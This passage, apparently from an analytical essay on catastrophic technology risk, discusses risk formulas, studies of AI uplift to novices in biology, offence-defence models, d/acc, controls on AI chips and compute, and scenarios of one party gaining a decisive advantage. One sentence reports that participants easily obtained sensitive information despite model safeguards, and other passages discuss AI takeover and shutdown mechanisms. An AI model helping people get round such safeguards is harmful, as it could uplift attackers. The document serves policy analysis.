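The definition of a disaster matters just as much. In an earlier model that Sotos describes, Cooper (2013) gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a germ that kills, on average, half of humanity. Those numbers imply about a thousand releases in the first year, yet civilisation lasted 8,000 years on average because Cooper counted it as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people remained. The same civilisation would pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent almost at once.

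### Who would try, and who would succeed

The value of p is largely guesswork. If it were one in a million for everybody, and everybody had the means, about 8,000 people would try each year. Airline pilots offer a rough comparison, since each could kill everyone on board. There are a few hundred thousand of them, and investigators have blamed a handful of crashes since 1990 on pilots who meant to crash, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150 people. That is very roughly one deliberate crash for every one or two million years of pilots' work.

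So one in a million is not an absurd figure for killing a planeload of strangers, but it may be too high for killing a large part of humanity. Most terrorists have a goal, such as territory or a change of government, and a plague that also killed their supporters would defeat it. Governments can sometimes bargain with them or deter them. Those who want mass death for its own sake are probably much rarer, but Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Sotos also includes accidents and incompetence in P, so even a peaceful laboratory adds to the total.

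The best reason to think the formula overstates the risk is that people who want to cause mass harm may lack the skill to do it. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread disease failed. It killed people with nerve gas instead, on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The formula also multiplies averages, which assumes that the wish to destroy and the ability to do it are unrelated. But someone who has spent ten years becoming a good virologist usually has colleagues, a career and much to lose, and someone consumed by hatred may struggle to keep a laboratory job. If people who want to cause mass harm are less likely than others to have the skill, the true risk is lower than the formula's estimate.

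This protection weakens as a technique gets easier, because using it no longer takes ten years of steady work. It also fails against someone who learns the skill in order to do harm. Sotos notes that if even one capable person is certain to act, a low average probability among the others makes no difference.

The formula also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. A hundred members of one cult are closer to one actor than to a hundred, and a violent ideology can raise p for many people at once. Suppose NpsT is 2 in half of all decades, when some apocalyptic movement is popular, and zero in the other half. The average is still 1, but the chance of a disaster in any decade is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the attempts were spread evenly. Clustering therefore lowers the risk from a plague that needs only one release.

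Clustering may raise the risk from "easy nukes", because a single bomb would not devastate civilisation but hundreds might. Bostrom expects that after the first attack, people everywhere would get the idea. But police learn from attacks too, and a series of failed attempts would probably lead to better detection. The formula leaves out this learning, which is the open society's usual strength, though it helps only if society survives the early attacks.

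Such a technology may also be impossible. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it is possible, the 63 per cent falls to about 32 per cent.

### Nielsen's friendly world

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the belief that no cheap and simple "recipe for ruin" will ever be found. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are.

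He describes a continuum of positions between his hypothesis and Bostrom's, and did not want his to be a strict opposite. As he words his, both can be true. A technology that killed a fifth of humanity every century, but never everyone, would fit Bostrom's definition of devastation without extinguishing civilisation.

For most of his life, Nielsen believed in a friendly world, so he thought people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly bad applications, such as leaded petrol. He now doubts that this policy will always be right. He complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly world as obvious, and that others refuse to discuss the question, which amounts to choosing the same answer without arguing for it.

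The simplest reason for optimism is that people have made a vast number of inventions and none has ended civilisation. How reassuring this is depends on how many inventions are still to come. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, if a thousand inventions have not ended civilisation, there is about an even chance that at least one of the next thousand will. Even this estimate may be too hopeful, because the rule treats all inventions alike, and later ones tend to be more powerful.

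Another argument is that if some simple arrangement of common materials could destroy the world, it would presumably have come about by chance over billions of years, and we would not exist. Nielsen replies that matter can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of them have occurred by chance. People who understand the underlying science do not search at random, so they can find arrangements that have never occurred naturally.

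Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once somebody knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, the entire deserts might burn. He has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the story still illustrates how a planet's inhabitants could go their whole history with no reason to suspect that a recipe for ruin existed.

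He also calculates that, at wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000. The American B83 bomb cost even less per kilotonne, about $8,000 in 2023 dollars. Because the energy is so cheap, the world's safety depends on the materials being hard to get, and a new discovery could in principle make them easier to get.

Nobody can test either hypothesis in the ordinary way. Inventing a doomsday device would be evidence against the friendly world hypothesis, but it would be dangerous, and failing to invent one would be little evidence about technologies still to come. Nielsen thinks that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should make everyone cautious, because people could hardly have foreseen them. These examples are good evidence that the world contains dangers people don't foresee, but weaker evidence that ruin can be cheap and unstoppable,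 since people learned to manage fire and nuclear weapons stayed expensive. Engineered pathogens are the most serious candidate for that kind of ruin, because they copy themselves and much of what an attacker lacks is knowledge and skill.

### How much AI helps beginners in biology

AI models might supply both. Researchers call this extra help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The results depend heavily on whether participants work at a computer or in a laboratory.

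The largest published laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, without a teacher or written protocol. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading language models of the time, with the usual safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

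Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked were reached by more people with AI than without it. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have.

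The effect was much larger for tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better still when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement reduced performance. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

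Earlier trials suggest that AI models are becoming more helpful with planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial of 100 students and experts, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

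The language models in the 2025 trial did little to help novices in the lab. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire only by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found another cause. The models often gave wrong advice, including recommending the wrong materials, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Better models give better advice even though they don't improve a beginner's manual skill, so the 2025 result probably understates what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

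Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on expert judgement from about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The 2025 trial gives them some support, because five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet for guidance. But those beginners had a stocked laboratory, and nobody was trying to stop them.

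Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for such a difference in one task and found none, but few of their participants had much experience. If trained people gain more, the PubMed authors Sotos counted matter more than the general public.

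None of these experiments measured the chance of a successful attack, which would require many things besides the tasks tested. If s were 1.4 times as high in the example of a million capable people, the ten-year risk would rise from 63 to 75 per cent. With 10,000 people, it would rise from 1 to 1.4 per cent. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

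### Falling costs and a growing N

AI may increase the number of people capable of mass harm more than it increases each one's chance of success, because expert help that only a government can afford soon becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could correctly answer 75 per cent of the questions in a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of DNA sequencing, a famous example of rapid progress, fell about a quarter as fast.

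If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, the AI needed for a project that would cost $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years and less than $500 in three. The real decline may be slower. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given ability falls about 75-fold a year when the ability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At fivefold, the same AI would still cost only $8,000 after three years. People may not need to pay a company at all, since Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best downloadable models that run on a home computer's graphics card a year or less behind the leading models.

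These prices are for answers to test questions. Someone who wants to do harm also needs materials, equipment and practice, and the scarcest requirement limits how fast the number of people who could do mass harm can grow. Free expert advice would not have given anybody a nuclear bomb in 1950, because plutonium was too scarce. In biology, the main shortage has more often been expertise, so cheap AI should increase that number more there.

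When N is growing, past safety is a poor guide to future risk. Sotos calculated that a median survival of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable people rises by one per cent a year. In a more extreme case, 10,000 people are capable in the first year and the number grows tenfold annually, with p and s as in the table. The chance that a disaster has happened is then about 1 per cent by the end of the second year, about 10 per cent by the end of the third and 67 per cent by the end of the fourth. A government that waited for a first attack before acting would most likely see three years without one and conclude that the technology was safe.

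## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

If ten times as many people learn how to make a plague, the risk stays about the same as long as each attempt becomes ten times less likely to succeed. Defenders of the open society put much of their hope in making attacks less likely to succeed. They expect free people to develop vaccines, air filters and secure software faster than a few malicious people can find ways around them.

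Whether that hope is realistic depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones expressed it as a ratio of costs. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million in its defence, the balance is 3 to 1. The balance varies with the kind of conflict and the attacker's goal. For example, an army too weak to conquer a country may still be able to burn its crops.

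### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defence can change when both sides double their spending, although a fixed ratio implies that it can't. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader goes through the gap. If both sides double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through it, so the extra money helps the defender far more. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap.

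In their model of computer attacks, both sides search a program for flaws. A flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not is a "zero day", and the attacker can exploit it. Suppose the program has N flaws and the two sides search independently. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have this many zero days:

A × (N − D)/N

The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

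| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching for flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. When each side has found only 10 flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. By the time each has found 90, the defender already knows about most of the attacker's discoveries.

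On this model, better AI tools for finding flaws could make software less safe for a while before making it much safer. The less safe period might be short if both sides use similar tools, because they would then tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But defenders get ahead only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them in new code. The model leaves out the time it takes to install a repair on every computer, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

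The same pattern should appear wherever a defender can protect any weak point by covering it fully, and can eventually cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, and they left pathogens for later work. Vaccines don't seem to meet them either. Each vaccine covers only one or a few weak points, and someone who can design new germs could choose from more of them than anyone could vaccinate against. Filtering indoor air does better, because filters also remove germs that nobody has identified.

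### From active shields to d/acc

Eric Drexler was looking for general defences of this kind long before anyone could build the weapons he feared. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would seek out and destroy attackers. The immune system that Joy thought might turn on the biosphere was one of them. Drexler expected the designers to run an arms race in the laboratory, inventing attackers to test their shields. He also wanted the shields to have built-in limits, so that their owners could not use them for conquest. The idea survives at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Its chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* discusses "Multipolar Active Shields", for a world with many centres of power.

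Drexler's shields are still hypothetical, and so are the machines they were meant to fight. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a more practical programme, which he called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. Buterin sorts the protective technologies into four fields.

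| Field | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supplies | Satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filters, cheap tests, masks, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where people readily agree who the attacker is, such as theft from an account | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs, replacements for passwords |
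| Information | Attacks where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Some defensive technologies already work. The Starlink satellites kept Ukraine connected during the war, and Community Notes adds corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines how the biological defences would work together in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most people do nothing at first, because filters already clean the air in most buildings. Later, about 60 per cent put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and after two months the outbreak is over.

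Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air prevents half of those infections, and masks and staying at home prevent half of the rest, each person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. Defenders don't need to know in advance which germ an attacker will choose. But these measures would do little against a disease that spreads through water or mosquitoes, and people might notice a germ with a long incubation period too late.

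Buterin wants defences that people can use without a central authority, partly because the authority may itself be the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Where attack is easy, frightened people also look for a protector, who may then stay in charge for good. Defences such as air filters and secure phones work no matter who is in charge, and they are hard to use as weapons.

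Buterin also argues that easy defence makes free government easier to keep. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks this was possible partly because its mountains are hard to invade. The flat Eurasian steppes had no such protection, and people there lived under much harsher rule. His argument is plausible, but mountains have not given Afghanistan the same freedom. Terrain that keeps out an emperor may also protect a local warlord from anyone who might remove him, so easy defence probably helps freedom most where people have already established it.

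A partial shift towards defence might not help states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons can then keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. A shift from a very large attack advantage to a moderate one therefore improves a country's defences but may still leave it worse off. But this result applies to states that weigh the consequences and can deter each other. A better air filter helps against a cult that releases a plague, even if it stops only some infections.

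### Whether faster invention brings antidotes in time

Buterin wants people to choose which technologies come first. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, argued in 2022 that more and faster invention would make people safer even if nobody could choose the order. He was responding to Bostrom's image of an urn from which people sooner or later draw a black ball.

Tabarrok assumed that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, so a society that had invented everything would be safe. In his view, the danger lies in inventing a dangerous technology before its antidote. He thought antidotes would be plentiful because technology is versatile. Vaccines, better masks or genetic improvements to the immune system might each stop an engineered plague. Even if anyone could make a nuclear bomb, people might construct blast-resistant buildings or live so far apart that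 no bomb could kill many of them.

He first considered what happens when more people invent at once. Picture an urn of n balls that contains one danger and its one antidote, and let people draw k balls at a time until the urn is empty. The chance that the danger and the antidote come out in the same handful is (k − 1)/(n − 1), because k − 1 of the other n − 1 balls share a handful with the danger. If they come out in different handfuls, either is equally likely to be first. So the danger strictly precedes its antidote with probability

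½ × (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

Tabarrok is right that wider invention helps, but in this model it helps very little. With 100 balls in the urn, the danger comes out before its antidote 50 per cent of the time if people draw one ball at a time, and 45 per cent of the time if they draw ten at a time. Even if they drew half the urn at once, the danger would come first a quarter of the time. With five dangers, each with its own antidote, drawing ten balls at a time instead of one raises the chance that all five antidotes arrive in time only from about 3 per cent to about 5 per cent.

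Doubling the priority of protective research helps more than inventing ten times as many things at once. If people invent one thing at a time but are twice as likely to invent the antidote next as the dangerous technology, the dangerous technology comes first with a probability of one in three.

This works only if people can tell the two kinds of ball apart. Tabarrok pointed out that nobody could have predicted every use of quantum mechanics, and that cheaper ways to make vaccines may also make it cheaper to produce pathogens. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, also expects it to be hard to tell them apart, since many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Tabarrok was happy for individual researchers to avoid work that looks dangerous, but he did not trust governments to choose for everyone. He argued that a ban on using lasers to enrich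 uranium would stop companies that make fuel for power stations but not North Korea.

Air filters and masks are easier to classify as defensive, because few people would mistake them for weapons. A government or charity can therefore favour them without having to classify every other invention.

Tabarrok also argued that moving faster shortens the time between a danger and its antidote. An antidote that would have come ten years after the danger comes after five if everything moves twice as fast. But people also have to manufacture the antidote and get it to everyone, and faster invention may not speed that up. The table shows how long a society is unprotected if this takes two years at any pace of invention.

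| Pace of invention | Antidote due 10 years after the danger | Antidote due 3 years before the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 years | None |
| Twice as fast | 7 years | 6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Faster progress helps a lot when the antidote comes after the danger, although people are still unprotected for at least the two years it takes to distribute the antidote. When the antidote comes first, faster progress does harm because it leaves less time to distribute it before the danger appears. People would have three years at today's pace but less than four months at ten times that pace, so a society that would have been safe is instead unprotected for more than 20 months. Tabarrok's argument still holds if the same progress also speeds up factories, clinical trials and deliveries, but these often depend on people and institutions that change slowly.

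A critic made a similar objection at the time. Even if people learned to remake a planet's atmosphere in the same year that they learned to settle other planets, somebody could ruin the Earth before the first settlement could survive on its own. Tabarrok replied that by "antidote" he meant something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both arrive together. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, it might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents.

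The reply saves the argument by making its main assumption much stronger. It is plausible that every danger can be countered by some technology, but much less plausible that the counter is always cheap and quick enough to use at once. The prices are also misleading, because a virus copies itself. The attacker might pay $5 for the first infection and nothing for the next billion, while the defender would pay about $8 billion for a dose for everyone on Earth. The world can easily afford that, since it is less than a hundredth of one per cent of annual output, but it would be difficult to spend the money in time.

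Tabarrok later argued that history suggests the offence-defence balance rarely changes, because death rates from conflict show no clear trend over the centuries although weapons have changed enormously. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that death rates also depend on how often people decide to fight, so they do not measure the balance. Nuclear missiles made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, but the countries that own them have not used them against each other, so this change hardly shows in the death rate.

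*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* makes another hopeful argument by comparing the fear that attack will outpace defence to the old fear that the world would run out of oil. When oil became expensive, people drilled in new places and found ways to use less. Similarly, people who suffer more attacks are likely to spend more on protection. This describes burglary and computer crime quite well, because people can respond to many small losses by improving their security. It works less well for an attack that could kill a large part of the population the first time it succeeds.

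### Who pays for protection

Even when a cheap defence exists, people may not buy enough of it. Suppose an air filter costs a restaurant $1,000 a year. It saves the owner $300 by keeping the staff healthy, and saves $3,000 for the customers and everyone they would have infected. The filter is worth more than three times its price, but the owner loses $700 by buying it.

Markets usually supply too little of what economists call public goods, which people benefit from whether or not they pay. Nielsen thinks safety and security are often public goods, and that Buterin has not explained how the market should change to make them profitable. His example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because other companies would have had more reason to prepare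 for the next pandemic.

A libertarian might answer that customers would pay extra for clean air if they could tell which air was clean. Buterin's pocket testers would help, since a restaurant could advertise its readings. But customers would still ignore part of the benefit, which goes to the strangers they might otherwise infect later.

Buterin agrees that maximising profit will not automatically produce the right technologies. He points out that solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern had led companies and governments to fund research. His own field has relied partly on luck, which a society can't count on. Balvi, which funds research on airborne disease, got its money from a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. By Buterin's account, it has used the money well, on ultraviolet lamps, air monitors, vaccines and early warning systems.

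Buterin also suggests in *d/acc* that the law should hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners of computers and laboratories would then have a reason to secure them. For moderate harm, this is a good way to make owners bear the costs that poor security imposes on others, but a small clinic with an old server could not pay for a national blackout. For the largest harms, somebody has to pay for protection in advance, and that will usually be a government. Government funding need not defeat Buterin's purpose, because a school can keep using its air filter whatever happens to the ministry that bought it.

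### Keeping the means of attack from attackers

Some critics doubt that better defences will be enough. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper predicts that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology will let terrorists attempt attacks that only great powers could once manage. It proposes keeping these abilities away from terrorists, much as governments have tried to do with nuclear materials.

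They propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect the trained parameters of their best models from theft. AI companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, as firms that make DNA to order can refuse orders for the DNA of known pathogens.

These controls are meant to reduce the number of people capable of an attack, whereas d/acc is meant to reduce their chance of success, and a society can use both. The comparison with uranium is imperfect, though, because a bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did in 1945, while the cost of reaching a given AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a dangerous task needs a thousand chips this year, it may need fewer than a hundred next year, and inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller collections of chips. So these controls probably delay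 the spread of an ability rather than prevent it.

Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing the most advanced AI, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they write that some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. They argue that Buterin's programme would therefore not make it safe for governments to regulate AI lightly while companies release very capable models to everyone. They want an internationally agreed "off switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development.

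Barnett and Scher's claim about biology is strongest for a skilled team, which can choose its germ, time and place while defenders have to prepare for all of them. It is weaker for amateurs, since even Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists failed at biological attacks. Defences that work against many germs also reduce the attacker's advantage in choosing one. But Barnett and Scher's argument doesn't depend on attack being easier in every field, because excellent defences against other kinds of attack won't make up for one that can kill a large part of humanity.

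Nielsen reaches a similar but milder conclusion. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if there are no cheap recipes for ruin. If there are some, he thinks it is only a good start, because it offers no way to avoid discovering them.

### The defenders' head start

Delay still helps if defenders use the time to prepare. Drexler's plan depended on this, since responsible builders had to have working shields before anyone else could make a dangerous replicator. In AI, a few companies have the most capable models first, and everyone else gets the same abilities later. In the meantime, those companies can use a new ability for defence or give early access to people who maintain important systems.

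Suppose attackers get an ability L months after the leading developers do, and defenders need d months, counted from when the developers get it, to find and install the protection it makes possible. If d is larger than L, the attackers have d − L months to do damage. Otherwise, the protection is in place by the time they get the ability.

In software, defence can sometimes keep pace with attack. In 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones. SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw before the faulty code appeared in an official release, so it never reached ordinary users.

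Defenders also have advantages besides being first. They can work openly, read private source code and usually spend more on computing than criminals. But their lead is a year or less for models that run on a home computer, and criminals who can rent larger computers may not have to wait as long. A thief who copies a leading model removes the lead, so there is good reason to guard the parameters even if the ability will spread eventually. The lead is also wasted if a company rushes its model to market before the people who run hospitals and power stations have had time to use it.

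In *d/acc*, Buterin answers the criticism he found most compelling, that there may not be enough time. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that, nobody will have fitted filters to most of the world's buildings or rewritten most of its software. Buterin would try liability first. If he became convinced something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

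One way to buy time would be to put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, though not in home computers. The hardware would stop working unless three international bodies each sent it a signature every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep some machines running while shutting down others, but any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. Buterin's programme might therefore need a central authority to buy time for its other measures, although he designed it to avoid relying on one.

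### Computer attacks and plagues

Criminals tested computer defences on a large scale in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate, and AI probably played a part in many of the breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the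 world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

The British centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. It is encouraging that AI had not made these attacks unstoppable, but many organisations had not installed defences that had often been available for years. Better AI for finding unknown flaws would not have helped much, because unknown flaws were not the main problem.

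This supports both Nielsen's worry about who pays and the objection to Tabarrok about distribution. It also supports the comparison with oil, at least for now. Most victims can recover, and a company that has just lost its customers' data has a strong reason to buy better protection. The same attackers could do far more harm if they switched off power or water for weeks, but countries have had many smaller attacks to learn from.

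Defenders have fewer chances to learn and less time to respond in biology than in software. A programmer can fix a flaw once and send the fix around the world at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to reach people one dose at a time. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and volunteers received the first trial doses of a vaccine in March. Regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise a vaccine until December. A year later, most people in low-income countries had not had a dose. Buterin wants people everywhere to have access to a vaccine or similar protection within a month of an outbreak. AI could help by designing it sooner, but most of the delay with Covid-19 came after the vaccine had been designed.

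A head start is also harder to use in biology. An AI company that finds a flaw in a program can tell the people who wrote it, so they can fix it. If the company learns that its model could help someone design a thousand dangerous germs, it can refuse to assist, but no one can make the human body resistant to all of them.

Biological attacks are harder to test in advance than cyberattacks. A hacker can buy a copy of a program and attack it in private thousands of times before trying a real target. Someone who wants to know whether a new germ spreads from person to person has to infect people, and a failed attempt may alert the authorities. Better computer simulations could weaken this protection.

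The best biological defences are those that people can put in place before they know what the threat is, such as systems for cleaning indoor air, stocks of good masks and regular testing of sewage. A software company can update a million computers overnight, but fitting filters to a million buildings would take years, so the work would have to start before an outbreak.

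## Whether rivals can stop one party from dominating

Vaccines and air filters protect people from someone spreading a germ, but they do little against a government or company that becomes stronger than all the others put together. Open societies rely on rivalry to prevent that. In a balance of power, when one state grows dangerously strong, the others have a reason to arm, share what they know and ally against it. Between 1792 and 1815, the states of Europe formed seven coalitions against France. France defeated the first five before the sixth and seventh defeated Napoleon.

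In the third century BC, six Chinese states failed to contain Qin, which was stronger than any one of them but probably not stronger than all six together. They formed alliances, but Qin bribed their ministers, made separate deals and conquered them one at a time between 230 and 221 BC.

A balance of power needs rivals whose combined strength is comparable to the leader's. They also have to see the threat and join forces in time. Napoleon's enemies had time to lose five wars before they defeated him. If AI let one party pull ahead in a year, its rivals might have time for only one attempt to stop it.

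### A decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others. Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who expect such an advantage think it would arise. They expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that the developer with the best AI improves fastest and even a small lead grows. The leader would then use its AI to design weapons and defences, such as missile shields that cancel nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Finally, it would disarm its opponents, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes.

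An attempt to dominate could fail at several points. Even a brilliant design for a missile shield is useless until somebody builds thousands of interceptors. A country that wants to disarm a nuclear power must also destroy or block nearly every missile, including those on submarines, and it cannot rehearse the attack. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war. Soviet spies also copied the design, which shortened the American lead.

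Rivals may also act before the lead becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to giving a rival control of the world. They might start with secret cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage would give a leader a strong reason to hide its progress, and a false alarm could start a war. Satellites can spot a new data centre but not a discovery that makes an old one ten times as useful.

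### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected in 2008

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one party could gain a runaway lead on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or even hours. He argued that people improve their tools but cannot redesign their brains, whereas an AI that could improve its own design would also get better at making the next improvement.

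Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might bring an AI system to a threshold where its progress sustained itself, and that the system would then need little from the rest of the world. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction began to grow by itself once each neutron led, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron.

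Hanson agreed that AI might speed up growth enormously. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and that another such change might shorten the doubling time to weeks. But he expected all parts of the economy to speed up more or less together. He thought a capable mind consisted mostly of a huge stock of knowledge and many specialised tools, so projects that traded and copied these would beat a project that tried to make everything itself. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help people build better tools, but his laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the world.

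The two men predicted different things, although neither gave a timetable.

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Many, fairly close together | One, far ahead after the jump | Several, fairly close together |
| Source of ability | A large stock of knowledge and tools | A few insights into general intelligence | General learning methods applied to vast amounts of human writing |
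| Who can build it | Projects that trade with a wide economy | Perhaps a small team | Mostly companies with billions to spend |
| Pace | Fast, but shared | A jump within weeks or hours | Faster than before, but over years |

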